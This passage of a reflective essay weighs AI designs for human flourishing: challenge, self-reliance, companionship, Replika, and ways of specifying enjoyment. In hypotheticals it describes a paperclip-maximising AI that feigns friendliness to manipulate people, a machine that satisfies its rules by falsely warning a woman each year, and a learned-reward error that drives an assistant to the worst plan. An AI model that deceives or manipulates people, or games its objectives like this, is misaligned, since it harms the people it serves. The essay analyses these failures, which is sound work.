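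However, the numbers depend on whose probabilities are used. If one of two unmarked buttons always wins, a player who presses each half the time gets the maximum of 1 bit, because her choice completely determines the result. But if she doesn't know which button wins, the game will feel like a lottery. The formula is more plausible if it uses her beliefs about how her choices affect the result. This may also help explain why slot machines can absorb people for hours although skill doesn't affect the result, since some players may believe that it does.

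Even a perfect measure of flow would show only how much people enjoy what they are doing, so a machine that maximised flow could fill their days with activities they would not endorse.

### Why an unused shortcut can spoil a challenge

Yudkowsky warns in *31 Laws of Fun* that offering a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who refuse the offer. He pictures a computer game with an always-visible side corridor that leads past all the enemies to the end of the level. A player who takes it can still collect everything they could have earned by fighting.

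An ideally rational player couldn't be worse off, because she could ignore the corridor, but actual people have to keep deciding to ignore it. Yudkowsky adds that losses hurt people about twice as much as equal gains please them, so someone who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen may mostly feel the loss of the other thirteen. This part of his case is weaker. One reader later pointed to a report that extra choices rarely make people less satisfied, and another said they often enjoyed rejecting many bad options.

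Players did recognise the corridor from games they had played, though. One said that players can bypass almost every obstacle in *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* by crawling through the ventilation system, and that this undermines an otherwise well-designed game. Another finds *Skyrim* more satisfying on a hard setting, but he can lower the difficulty at any time and feels tempted to do so after every difficult battle.

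Still, many shortcuts do no harm. Marathon runners know they could take a bus to the finish, and few of them seem to enjoy the race less because of it. Suits's definition suggests that this is because the bus would get a runner to the finishing line, the prelusory goal, but she would not have run the race. The corridor, by contrast, gets the player everything the game offers, including the win. A shortcut seems to do the most harm when it counts as success under the activity's own rules, because the player then has to supply the missing rule and enforce it on herself.

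If this is right, a designer may sometimes be able to keep the shortcut but make it count as something else, as mountaineers do when they distinguish climbing Everest from visiting it. A designer could also let players choose the difficulty at the start and then lock it, although this would be hard on players who misjudged their ability.

### How to help people without running their lives

A powerful helper can offer people a shortcut in everything they do. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky argues that help can harm people in two ways. It can be so strong that their choices no longer affect what happens to them, or so reliable that they stop trying. Some children of very rich parents already have the second problem, because with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund they don't need to do much.

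A helper could avoid the second problem by pretending that it would not step in. Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. This wish is about the world outside their heads, like the wish for a real lover instead of a convincing puppet.

His example of the first problem is an AI that ensures a man has at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 by himself, so it gives him $250. On one view, he made 99.975 per cent of the money, but on another, his work made no difference, because the AI would have given him the whole million if it had predicted that he would do nothing. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an AI that gives the man $1,000,000 whatever he does. The second AI gives far more money but interferes less, because every dollar the man earns adds to his total.

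| Policy | Total if he works | Total if he does nothing | Difference his work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top him up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give him $250 whatever he does | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Give him $1,000,000 whatever he does | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

If he works, the first two policies lead to the same payment and the same total. They differ in what the AI would have done if he hadn't. Yudkowsky describes this difference in terms of how the AI reaches its decision, and worries that it makes people very hard to help. Readers suggested a simpler test, based on how much the result would change if the person worked more or less, and whether that would be in proportion to the change in work. The last column applies this test, which is also easier for a designer to use because it requires no view about free will.

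Yudkowsky's own proposal is to improve the rules of the world and then leave people to get on with their lives. The rules would have to be stable, the same for everyone, and simple enough to understand. He compares them to gravity. Nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because people know that it makes no exceptions, and so they learn how to build aeroplanes that fly. He found a similar idea in the legal practice of following precedent. He had taken it for a superstitious respect for the past until he learned that it makes the law predictable, so that people can plan around it. Modern legal systems fail his test badly, because nobody can know all the laws. (He suggested that the whole of the law should be short enough to read in a month, with eight hours' sleep a night and regular bathroom breaks.)

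One reader objected that rules good enough to improve people's lives might be too complicated for them to understand, which would leave them living under an alien mind, even if a friendly one. Yudkowsky answered that people can predict a judge's decisions, however complicated the reasoning, because they think much as the judge does. But he conceded that this doesn't work for a mind much smarter than theirs.

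An AI that could predict how everybody would live under each possible set of rules could also choose people's lives by choosing the rules. Yudkowsky's stricter test, which looks at how the AI made its decision, would rule this out. The readers' test would allow it, as long as people who acted differently under those rules would have got different results. I don't see how any very capable designer could pass the stricter test except by refusing to look at the consequences of the rules, which would be reckless.

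Stable rules can also do harm, because gravity acts the same way when a child falls out of a window. Yudkowsky's own reasoning about cancer implies that a helper should catch the child and not worry about her self-reliance. The proposal therefore works best in a world whose rules already prevent disasters, so that people can safely live with the results of their own choices.

Yudkowsky also prefers that people use their own brains and bodies, or tools they understand how to build. He remarked that a race between robot cars is a purer contest than a running race, since runners didn't design their own legs. Several readers replied that the cars' designers didn't design their own brains either. Yudkowsky answered that he had said "purer", not "pure". Self-reliance is then a matter of degree, and it is unclear how much of a person's strength must be her own before using it counts as living by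 her own efforts.

### Being needed

People who steer their own lives may still feel that their lives don't matter much if far more capable minds live alongside them. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky makes this complaint about C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Four children are supposed to be the heroes of the war against the White Witch, but the lion Aslan raises the army and defeats her. Yudkowsky says the plot would make more sense without Aslan.

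Yudkowsky's main example is the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its people live for about four hundred years in perfect health and get anything they ask for. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run their ships and their largest settlements. Yudkowsky objects that these people lack serious challenges and never seem to get any smarter. His main objection is that the Minds have taken over the role of main character and don't need the humans, who need to be needed.

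Banks writes in *A few notes on The Culture* that people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless. In the Culture, machines do the manufacturing, and human labour has become a kind of play or hobby. Where a factory needs intelligent supervision, the Culture can adjust how much it needs to suit the number of people who want to do it. An organisation called Contact also interferes in less fortunate civilisations for their own good, which lets everybody at home feel "vicariously useful".

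Yudkowsky doesn't think this is enough. If the Culture's easy life is good, that life needs no good works to justify it, and if it isn't, the people should change it. Contact may also run out of victims to rescue, and the Minds could do its work better and faster. *The culture novels as a dystopia* calls the human agents a sham, since the Minds could build better artificial ones. On this reading, the Culture's humans are closer to pets than to independent people.

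Other readers defended the Minds. One said that human societies keep falling to people who want power, and that the Culture needs the Minds to stop them. The same reader noted that the novels include a few humans whose judgement even the Minds respect. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (Jacobs, 2009) reports that when an interviewer asked Banks whether he would like to live in the Culture, he called it his "secular heaven". Banks knew exactly what the Minds did and still wanted to live there, but he had invented the Culture to suit himself, so his answer is weak evidence about what other people would want.

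The complaint is partly that people may lose control of their future, partly that they may lose the chance to contribute, and partly that they may dislike living beside their superiors. Chess suggests that people can bear the last of these. Computers have played better than any human for decades, but people still enjoy the game and admire its human champions. Tournaments exclude computers, which is a small version of Yudkowsky's suggestion that superior minds should stay off the humans' playing field. The alternative he mentions is to change people's emotions so that they don't mind being overshadowed.

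It is harder to keep superior minds from overshadowing people if people can become superior themselves. Yudkowsky wants humans to grow gradually into something like Minds. One reader pointed out that, out of billions of people, somebody will want to do it immediately, and the first to succeed could make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. To prevent this, some authority would have to limit how intelligent people may become, which is hard to reconcile with living by one's own strength.

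He also hopes that the first superintelligence will not be conscious, so that it can help people without becoming a character in their story. This might keep people from feeling overshadowed, since few people envy a tool. But it would not help people who want to be useful, because doctors would be out of work whether a tool or a brilliant colleague cured every disease.

### Purposes that people make up

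In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls it redundancy when machines do everything better than people, so people have no practical reason to do anything themselves. The problem extends well beyond jobs. Someone who jogs only to stay healthy would have no reason to jog if a pill kept her just as healthy.

He answers that people can adopt artificial purposes to have something to aim at. These purposes can have rules that exclude help from machines, since the point is for people to do the thing themselves. Suits had described something similar in his utopia, where people can get a house by asking for it telepathically, but one man decides to build houses by carpentry because it takes more skill.

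Obstacles can be real even when people choose them, as they do in sport. Golfers know that there are quicker ways to get a ball into a hole. Yet a golfer who accepts the rules can still miss a putt that she badly wanted to hole, and she doesn't have to believe anything false for this to matter to her. In the same way, the carpenter's struggle with the timber is not pretence just because he knows he could have the house at once. A chosen handicap becomes pretence only if people act as though they had not chosen it, for example if the carpenter told his family that they would freeze unless he finished the roof by winter.

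Supervising one of the Culture's factories is closer to pretence than playing golf is. If people get to supervise a factory only so that they can feel useful, the feeling depends on their not thinking too hard about whether the factory needs them. Calling the supervision a hobby, as Banks does with other work, would be more honest, but then it would no longer satisfy the wish to be useful.

Sport also shows that artificial purposes lack something valuable. Hurka thinks that people rightly admire Nelson Mandela more than Tiger Woods, because a difficult activity is better if it also brings about something good. If a button could cure every disease, people could still go through the procedures of medicine as a game, but they could not cure anyone who would otherwise have stayed ill. It would also be monstrous to withhold the button from real patients so that the game could be played. Hurka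 accepts this as a real loss, which he compares to the loss of compassion in a world without pain, but he thinks that a world without the need for such work may still be better on balance. This seems right to me, since nobody would bring back smallpox so that doctors could treat it.

Even so, some useful work might remain for people. Suppose a man asks his sister to sing at his wedding. He knows a machine could sing better, but he wants to hear her, so no machine can do it for her, however capable it is. She has to practise, she might forget the words, and it will matter to him as well as to her if she does.

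## What other people add that objects and simulations may not

The brother at the wedding will enjoy the song partly because his sister enjoys singing it, and if she forgets the words he will wince with her. In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky calls this sympathy, which means feeling pleasure or pain because another person does. He distinguishes it from empathy, which he uses to mean only predicting what another mind will feel or do. A good poker player has plenty of empathy in this sense, and may use it to win money from her friends.

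### From prediction to shared feeling

People can work out how a car functions by watching it, examining the parts and building a theory from scratch. Yudkowsky thinks this would never work for another person's brain, which is too complicated for anyone to find a good theory in one lifetime. But everyone has a similar brain that they can use as a model. To guess how a colleague will react to the news that somebody else got the promotion, you can imagine hearing it yourself and notice that you are angry.

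Anyone who predicts anger this way feels a little of it. The borrowed feeling becomes sympathy once it starts to affect what the person wants. Yudkowsky suggests that sympathy may have evolved first between relatives. A mother who smiles when her child smiles and winces when it winces will help the child in many ways without needing a list of its needs. The mirrored feelings already existed, whereas an abstract wish for her relatives to get what they want would have required a definition of "wanting" built into her brain.

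The same habit helps people keep allies. Vampire bats need only one specific urge to trade gifts of blood, but an animal that winces whenever its friends wince will avoid angering them in any way. Yudkowsky also thinks human sympathy is "on" by default, even towards strangers, and that people have to switch it off to fight a war. He admits he isn't sure of this and knows only a little anthropology.

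He attributes the shared feeling to mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. He mentions direct recordings from primates and brain scans of humans, and gives the example of holding up a finger. This evidence supports less than he infers from it. A cell that responds to somebody else's finger may help in recognising a movement, but that doesn't show that such cells help in recognising grief, and a person could recognise grief without sharing it or wanting to relieve it. His account doesn't depend on these cells, though. It requires that people use their own feelings to predict other people's, and that those feelings then move them to act, whichever part of the brain is responsible.

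### Predicting people without caring about them

A machine could predict people in another way. A person in a dark room can't temporarily use the visual part of her brain for hearing, but a computer can quickly reassign its resources. Yudkowsky infers that an AI would not need to put its own mind into a human state. It could build a separate model of the human, which would be a hypothesis about the world like any other, though larger than most. The model might use quite different methods, and the AI could keep the results from affecting its own goals.

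Yudkowsky's example is again the paperclip machine, at a time when it is still too weak to take what it wants and has to bargain with people. It predicts how they will react and does whatever will make them well disposed to it later. It might even display a smile when it made paperclips, to manipulate anyone who thought of it as a friend. Yudkowsky suggests that such a machine would see a person much as we would see a woodsaw with levers, some of which produce coins and some of which fire a bullet. Hatred is the wrong comparison, because people hate only things they think have minds.

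Suppose, with made-up numbers, that helping a customer uses up 2 of the machine's paperclips and that a grateful customer will bring it 5 if she returns. The machine will help if the chance of her returning is above 40 per cent. A shopkeeper in the same position also shares the customer's relief, which is worth 3 paperclips to him, so he will help even if she will never return. While customers keep coming back, the two behave the same way.

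This resembles Yudkowsky's argument about boredom, since in both cases a machine can get the practical benefit without the human feeling. It shows that a machine could understand people without caring about them, but not that every machine would lack sympathy. He allows that a fair share of evolved alien species might have sympathy too, because anything that evolved once could evolve again. Species without it might trade with us and keep treaties for fear of reprisals, but they would see us, and each other, only as a means to an end. He therefore puts sympathy ahead of boredom on his list of what humans would need to find in aliens to relate to them at all.

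### A partner made to order

People could also keep their sympathy but have no conscious being to feel it for. *Interpersonal Entanglement* starts with a chat room remark that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would greatly improve most people's lives. Yudkowsky agrees that this beats many famous utopias, and objects only to the catgirls. He uses the word for any romantic partner, of either sex, that has no conscious experience and is designed to suit the user. A friend of his once wanted to spend a million years with such partners, and said he would edit his brain if he got bored. Two years later, the friend had changed his mind.

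Yudkowsky objects to made-to-order partners because he thinks love is the most complicated thing people do. People tend to underrate its complexity compared with calculus, for example, because their brains handle so much of it without conscious effort. Love draws on being kind to friends, negotiating with allies and outwitting enemies, and sympathy ties each lover's happiness to the other's. A made-to-order partner would supply the pleasure without any of this. Romance would become a single-player game, and people's most complex enjoyment would disappear.

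He admits that men and women don't suit each other very well at present. A pregnancy takes nine months of a woman's time and may take only a few minutes of a man's, so natural selection has given the sexes partly conflicting interests, and neither is what the other would have designed. He can easily imagine men and women withdrawing to opposite sides of the galaxy with their ideal partners and never meeting again. He would rather make small changes to the desires and behaviour of both sexes, and is willing to bet that a few "psychological nudges" could remove 90 per cent of the needless frustration for a large part of the population, though that figure is a guess.

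One reader asked why changing people's brains to keep the sexes together counted as solving the problem, while separating them counted as running away from it. Another replied that a couple who overcome their differences get both happiness and the satisfaction of having solved something difficult. Hurka values hard games for much the same reason. The second reader accepted that this reasoning has limits, because some couples' problems would take a ridiculous effort to solve, and they may be better off separating.

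A third reader doubted that romance is the most complex thing people do and suggested parenting and politics, neither of which makes much sense with simulated participants. If that reader is right, people could lose romance and still have something equally complex. But they would have lost a great deal, so Yudkowsky's worry doesn't depend on which activity is the most complex.

Yudkowsky's argument depends much more on what the simulated partner replaces. He compares it with a human relationship, but one reader asked whether a lover without consciousness is worse than involuntary celibacy. For someone who is alone and likely to stay so, the simulation takes away no existing relationship, though it may take away the motive to look for one. Other readers suggested using AI to give dating advice or introduce people, which would help with loneliness without removing that motive. At the end of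 the essay, Yudkowsky concedes that he can't show why his wish for humankind to stay together should bind anyone who doesn't share it.

### A demanding simulation

A reader calling himself Steppenwolf argued that Yudkowsky had imagined partners who were too easy. A chess computer plays to win even though it feels nothing, and the best player in the world might find it a more interesting opponent than any human. Similarly, a designer who understood exactly what makes a life go well could build a partner that challenged its user, disagreed with him and helped him grow. Humans are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so the best possible partner may be very unlike a human. Steppenwolf wrote that if people insist on human partners, the loss in quality of life could be staggering.

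This is a good answer to the complaint about simplicity, which is the main one in Yudkowsky's essay. But a simulated partner could also lack reciprocity, where each partner has wishes that the other has to take into account, and a mind that benefits from what its partner does. For example, a man might learn to cook for a partner who hates mushrooms. If the partner is a simulation that likes everything, he never has to learn. If it is a simulation with difficult tastes, he may become an excellent cook without anyone else benefiting.

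| Partner | Can it be complex? | Does it have wishes that may conflict with the user's? | Does anyone else benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant simulation | Hardly | No | No |
| Demanding simulation | Yes | It only behaves as if it did | No |
| Conscious partner designed to want whatever the user wants | Yes | No | Yes |
| Another human being | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The missing benefit to the other player hardly matters in chess, because few people play to do their opponent good. Even so, another reader pointed out that anyone who plays only against a computer misses playing with friends. The benefit to the other person matters a great deal in love. Most people who look after a sick partner want the partner to feel better, and would not be content to learn that nobody had been there, however well they had given the care.

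In his reply to Steppenwolf, Yudkowsky argues that someone who sympathises with a partner that feels nothing has either deceived himself into caring about a person who doesn't exist or stopped minding whether there is a person there. Such a person would also miss out on any future technology that let lovers share their feelings directly. But these may not be the only two possibilities. People cry over characters in novels without believing the characters are real, caring any less about their neighbours, or supposing that their tears help the character. A simulated partner might be just as harmless if its user treated it the way readers treat those characters. One reader compared simulated partners to pornography and romance novels, which tend to seem sad when they are all a person has but unremarkable when that person also has a partner.

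Kaj, another reader, thought the problem unlikely to arise, since most people would want companions that at least seemed conscious, and the easiest way to build those is probably to make them conscious. Such companions would have their own lives and join society like anyone else. There would then again be a mind that benefits. But if a conscious companion is designed to adore one particular man, somebody else has made the main choice of her life, which is hard to reconcile with the wish that people should direct their own lives. Yudkowsky says only that creating conscious beings to staff a volcano lair raises different objections.

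The worry extends beyond romance. A reader noted that people also differ in politics, religion and food, and that technology could give each of them company that agreed with them on everything. The reader called the result "an echo chamber for every mind". Somebody else pointed out that people could always leave and meet one another, and perhaps a few would do so only after a million years. By then they might have very little practice dealing with anyone who wanted something different.

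### Mattering in a small group

The smallest way to matter to others is to be good for one other person. In *Dunbar's Function*, Yudkowsky asks how large a community can be before most of its members stop mattering. The title refers to Robin Dunbar, who compared the size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, with the size of social groups in 36 genera of primates. Neocortex size explained 76 per cent of the variation in group size. Extending this relationship to humans gave a group size of 148, with a range from 100 to 230. People have since rounded the 148 to 150.

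Yudkowsky doesn't take the number literally. Hutterite farming communities do split at 150, because peer pressure no longer controls behaviour in larger groups, but hunter-gatherer bands usually have 30 to 50 members. Dunbar himself calculated that a group of 150 primates would have to spend 43 per cent of its time on grooming. In the online game *Ultima Online*, the most common size for a guild, or club of players, was about 60. The guild figures describe the groups that players form and maintain, which may not be the groups that make them happiest.

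Whatever the right number is, modern people live among far more people than that. Someone in a hunter-gatherer band who disliked a rule could talk to the person who made it, and could leave with some friends if that failed. An employee of a large company may never find out who made the rule. She also hears every day about richer or better-looking people, as though they made up a large part of the world. Yudkowsky cites a survey in which Harvard students said they would rather earn $50,000 while their peers earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while their peers earned $200,000.

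In a band, by contrast, it is fairly easy to be the best at something that matters. A constructed calculation gives an idea of the difference. Suppose that a group has n members and k activities that they all care about, and that everybody has an equal and independent chance of being the best at each. The chance that a given person is the best at one or more of them is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k

In a band of 50 people with 20 such activities, this is about 33 per cent. In a town of 5,000 with the same activities, it is 0.4 per cent. The town would need about 2,000 activities to match the band.

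People can invent new specialities, such as playing tennis with a football. Yudkowsky finds this a little artificial, because a speciality created only so that somebody can excel at it doesn't do much for anyone else. He prefers specialities that arise because a subject has grown too big for one person. Newton could specialise in physics, but nobody today could master all of it, even with no competition. If minds become able to keep up more relationships and divide their knowledge more finely, the number of real specialities will grow, and a larger community could give everyone a place. He thinks everybody could eventually belong to a single community, as long as the population grows more slowly than the possible size of such a community.

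His readers disagreed about how much other people's success hurts. One cited the economist Alex Tabarrok's doubts that rich neighbours make people unhappy, and added that people keep moving to rich countries. A second knew immigrants to Canada who had become quite despondent because their standing had dropped, even though their income had risen. An academic had seen some colleagues specialise until their field was small enough to stand out in. The most successful ones thought only other high-achieving academics counted, and saw everyone else as "assorted debris". If people can find a small group to stand out in within a larger world, the size of that world matters less than the calculation suggests.

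A person also doesn't have to be the best at anything to matter. The sister at the wedding may be the fourth-best singer in her family, but she matters because her brother knows her. Small groups help here because nobody can know thousands of people well. The difference between ranking highly and mattering to someone becomes important if machines can supply rank. In the discussion of the volcano lair, Yudkowsky considered surrounding people with human-shaped machines of lower status, so that their brains would conclude that they belonged to an elite. He doubted that this would work, and if it did, it would satisfy the wish to rank highly but not the wish to be of use to somebody.

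### Talking to strangers

Experiments can test whether people enjoy company and whether they know in advance that they will. In *Hello, stranger?*, Schroeder, Lyons and Epley recruited train passengers at four stations in and around London and randomly assigned them to start a conversation with another passenger, sit alone with their thoughts, or do whatever they normally did. The passengers predicted how the journey would feel compared with normal and then reported how it had felt, on a scale from −3 to 3 that combined happiness, sadness and pleasantness. In all, 383 people finished the survey.

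| Instruction | Expected | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to a passenger | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Sit alone | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Do as usual | 0.19 | 0.41 |

People who travelled as usual also rated the journey 0.41 points better than normal, so taking part in a study or getting a gift card may have cheered everyone up. The effect of talking is therefore the difference between the groups, about half a point on a seven-point scale, and it remained after the researchers allowed for how outgoing people were. The talking group included everyone told to talk, but only 78 per cent did, so the benefit of an actual conversation may be larger.

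However, about 11 per cent of those told to talk left the experiment as soon as they heard the instruction, compared with about 1 per cent of those told to sit alone. The average therefore probably underrepresents the people who would most have hated talking to a stranger.

In earlier experiments on trains and buses around Chicago (Epley and Schroeder, 2014), commuters expected a worse journey if they talked to a stranger than if they sat alone, but in fact had a better one. The Londoners expected talking to be better and only underestimated how much. The researchers traced the difference to the accidental use of an early draft of the instructions in the London study, which asked people to imagine having a conversation, whereas the Chicago version asked them to imagine trying to have one.

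They then tested this with 148 more commuters. People who imagined having a conversation expected a score of 1.00, and people who imagined trying to have one expected 0.48. The wording made no difference to what they expected from sitting alone. People seem to look forward to talking but dread starting, because they think the other person won't want to talk. Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study* reports that participants in the original research expected fewer than half of strangers to be willing to talk, but that everyone they approached was. The participants presumably didn't approach people who were asleep or wearing headphones.

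Schroeder and colleagues also describe an earlier laboratory experiment in which people expected to enjoy talking to their own romantic partner more than to a stranger of the opposite sex, but enjoyed both equally. A short chat in a laboratory is very different from a marriage, but the result matters for made-to-order partners because people have to choose a companion based on how much they expect to enjoy the company. If they regularly underrate company that nobody designed for them, they may choose a designed companion even when they would have liked an undesigned one just as much.

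The results from the London passengers show why liking something, wanting more of it and benefiting from it in the long run need to be measured separately. Those told to talk liked it, but when asked how likely they were to talk to somebody the next day, on a scale from 0 to 4, they averaged 1.46. That was well above the 0.58 average among those who had travelled as usual, but still on the unlikely side. The survey ended with the journey, so it can't show whether anyone was less lonely a month later.

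The talkers also reported learning more than the other two groups, and those who talked for longer reported learning more. So part of the pleasure of talking to strangers may be novelty, which people could also get from a good radio programme or perhaps a chatbot. The experiments compared talking with staying silent, and none compared it with talking to a machine. They support the claim that company is good for people's mood, but they don't show whether the companion has to have feelings.

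### Tasting the same chocolate

Company can also change an experience when nobody speaks. In *Shared Experiences Are Amplified* (2014), the psychologists Erica Boothby, Margaret Clark and John Bargh had participants taste pleasant chocolate while another person either tasted it too or did something else. The participants liked the chocolate more, and found it more flavourful, when the other person was also tasting it. Somebody was present both times, so company alone can't explain the difference. The study was small, with 23 female students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Sharing Makes Both Good and Bad Experiences More Intense*.

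The researchers repeated the experiment with very bitter chocolate, 90 per cent dark, to test whether sharing makes everything more pleasant. The New Republic's *Shared Experiences Make Them More Enjoyable* reports that people enjoyed this chocolate much less when they shared it. They also felt more absorbed in the experience and were more likely to think that the other person was on their wavelength. Sharing seems to intensify both pleasant and unpleasant experiences.

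Sympathy could explain this if each person imagined how the other was feeling and felt a little of it too. A simpler explanation is that people may concentrate harder on the taste when they know somebody else is tasting the same chocolate. Either way, the participants needed only to believe that another person was tasting it. The other person worked for the researchers, and may have disliked the chocolate or paid no attention to it. A convincing machine might produce the same effect, at least until the participant found out what it was.

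For a designer who wants to give people better lives, sharing people's bad moments is as important as sharing their good ones. A partner who shared only the good moments would raise total pleasure, but few people would call that partner a friend. Sympathy, as Yudkowsky describes it, includes wincing at another person's bad experiences.

### A companion with no wishes of its own

AI companions are the nearest existing thing to Yudkowsky's made-to-order partner. The Yale Review's *My AI Boyfriend* is a novelist's account of using one called Replika, which its makers say has forty million users. She used it for the article, disliked AI and had plenty of friends, so she was not a typical customer. She answered a few questions about what she wanted from a boyfriend, paid €78.99 for a year and named her companion Matt.

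The software's makers had removed reciprocity and advertised this as an advantage. In several messages, the software told her that it would have no desires or opinions to balance against hers. When she asked it to pick a favourite from the original leaders of a German terrorist group, it declined because it had no personal preferences. Its behaviour wasn't very complex either. When she suggested that it vary its sentences and occasionally use fragments, it began to write only in fragments.

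In spite of all this, she felt guilty when she left a conversation without saying goodbye. At a party, her friends urged her to tell the companion she hated it, and when she did, she felt as guilty as if she had hurt someone. She was sure that nobody was there, and she still thought it mattered whether somebody was. Neither half of Yudkowsky's reply to Steppenwolf describes her. She felt sympathy in response to the words on the screen, whatever she believed, as one would expect if sympathy is as automatic as he says. So a person's feelings towards a companion are poor evidence that anything is there to receive them.

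The essay shows how easily the three measures can give different results. She didn't like the conversations, but the app gave her a reward each time she opened it, including a hoodie for Matt to wear after seven days in a row. Rewards like these can make people return more often without improving the conversation, so the number of visits measures, at best, how much they want more. One of the testimonials she saw while signing up came from a man who said that his Replika girlfriend had him "hooked" and that he liked her replies far better than those of real people in chat groups. He evidently liked the app and wanted more of it, but his comment doesn't establish whether his life was going well, and the company had chosen which comments to show.

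The founders of such apps claim that a companion can be a "stepping stone" to healthier relationships with people. Talking to Matt did make the novelist desperate to talk to a man she was attracted to and to treat him with care, but she could also see how somebody with no such man to talk to might keep talking to Matt. To find out which outcome is more common, researchers would have to give companion apps to some lonely people and not to others, wait several months, and then count their friends and partners. Asking users which company they prefer wouldn't settle the question, since the commuters in Chicago preferred sitting alone until somebody made them talk.

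The novelist mentions that China, which is worried about its falling birth rate, has banned AI companies from having "design goals of replacing social interaction". Because the ban covers goals, it would apply to a company that set out to sell a replacement for friends, but it would be harder to enforce against one that only wanted its customers to come back every day, especially if that company trained its software on their approval. Enough daily visits could still replace a person's friends just as thoroughly.

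Matt was most entertaining at the birthday party, where the novelist's friends gathered round her phone, suggested what to type and giggled at the answers. For a few minutes they played her single-player game together, and the fun was in the other people's reactions.

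## Ways of specifying what people enjoy

Training an AI companion on customers' approval is one way to specify what people enjoy. A company could instead write rules, study what customers choose, or ask the machine to work out what they would want if they knew more. These four methods start from different information and fail in different ways.

### Writing rules

One way to specify what people enjoy is to write what we know about good lives as rules that a machine can apply. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* is a natural test case, although he wrote it for authors and futurists. One of its laws is that people's lives should keep getting better. The next is that they shouldn't know exactly what improvements are coming, so that each is a pleasant surprise.

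Suppose a woman's life improves by 1 point every year. She will come to expect this, and it will stop surprising her. If her life instead improves by either 0 or 2 points with equal chance, she will be pleasantly surprised in the good years and disappointed in the years when nothing improves. As long as her expectations are accurate, the good and bad surprises cancel out on average. A machine told to provide both steady improvement and surprise could get round this by falsely warning her every year that the next one will be dreadful. None of the 31 laws explicitly forbids lying to her, and according to one of them, telling people truths they haven't worked out for themselves doesn't always help them.

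Yudkowsky obviously didn't mean this. The woman can be sure that next year will be better without knowing whether it will bring a friend, a skill or a song, so the surprise can come from the kind of improvement rather than its size. A human reader finds this interpretation almost at once, but the law doesn't state it.

The conflict between protecting people from temptation and leaving them free is harder to resolve by interpretation. Yudkowsky suggests that dangerous options should have "correspondingly difficult locks", so that anyone able to open one will understand what is behind it. This works if skill and good judgement increase together, but a skilled chemist could open the lock on a very addictive drug in the week after her husband leaves her. A lock that tested her state of mind would protect her better, but the machine would then be deciding whether she was fit to choose.

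Other laws depend heavily on words that people can interpret differently. For example, life should not be too easy, but it should not be "pointlessly, unresolvably frustrating either". The players who disagreed about online games could both accept this law and still disagree about which frustrations were pointless. To apply the law, a machine would already need the judgement that the law was supposed to supply.

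Yudkowsky modelled his admission that his laws leave out humour on the Ninth Amendment to the US Constitution, so laws he hasn't mentioned may still count. A novelist who reads this will add jokes. A machine with only the list could infer that the list was incomplete, but could add only humour, the one omission Yudkowsky named. A modern language model would probably add jokes too, and might well read the other laws as charitably as a person would. But then most of the specification would come from the model's judgement rather than from the laws.

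### Learning from choices

People don't have to put their values into words if a machine can work backwards from what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes people's behaviour and looks for a reward function, a score for each situation, that would explain it. A common method, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, set out before criticising it, compares two short sequences of events. If R(h) is the total reward in one sequence and R(h′) the total in the other, the method assumes that a person picks h with probability

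P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(h) − R(h′))))

Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 points gives 95 per cent. The machine adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

This method can go wrong when people want variety. Rebecca Ratner, Barbara Kahn and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1999 that people making repeated choices sometimes picked items they liked less for the sake of variety. In a hypothetical case, a man choosing between two songs over an evening enjoys one far more but plays it only six times out of ten. The formula treats each choice as a separate test of which song he prefers, so it gives his favourite a lead of just 0.4 points, compared with 2.2 if he had played it nine times out of ten. As a result, the machine's estimate shows him as nearly indifferent between the songs.

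A better model would let the reward depend on what he had just heard, so that the other song scored more after three plays of the favourite. It might predict his playlist very well, but it wouldn't show whether he enjoyed the change. He may have been tired of his favourite, saving it for later, or hoping his guests would think he had wide tastes. Choices record what a person pursues, and the machine has to infer whether he also enjoys and endorses it. A designer can't fix this by assuming that people always chase too much novelty, because the Chicago commuters who preferred to sit alone were avoiding something new that they would have liked.

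Marklund and colleagues examine another way choices can mislead. In their example, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Her choice alone doesn't show whether vegetables are a terminal or an instrumental value for her.

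The researchers distinguish the reward of a situation, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, which also counts what is likely to follow. They show that a machine can do great harm by mixing up the two even slightly. Their example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an unpleasant step needed to reach the goal, with a reward of −1, and the goal itself, with a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state and usually has to wait there a long time before it can try again. It can stay at the unpleasant step indefinitely.

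Suppose a violinist applies for concerts and has a 1 per cent chance of getting one on any ordinary day. When she gets one, she spends a day on a rehearsal she dislikes, worth −1, and the next day gives a concert worth 100. A full cycle takes 102 days on average. A machine that manages her diary wrongly gives rehearsals a score of 5 because she never turns one down. Its other scores are correct.

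| Plan | Her true average per day | Average on the machine's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Apply, rehearse for one day, perform | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Never apply | 0 | 0 |
| Rehearse every day, never perform | −1 | 5 |

The machine still scores a concert 20 times as high as a rehearsal, but it chooses endless rehearsals, the worst plan available to her, because she can have one every day. A much smaller mistake would do the same damage, since any score above 0.99 for rehearsals would make the machine choose them.

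Marklund and colleagues describe the degree of confusion with a number β between 0 and 1. In a simplified form, the machine's mistaken reward is

r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V

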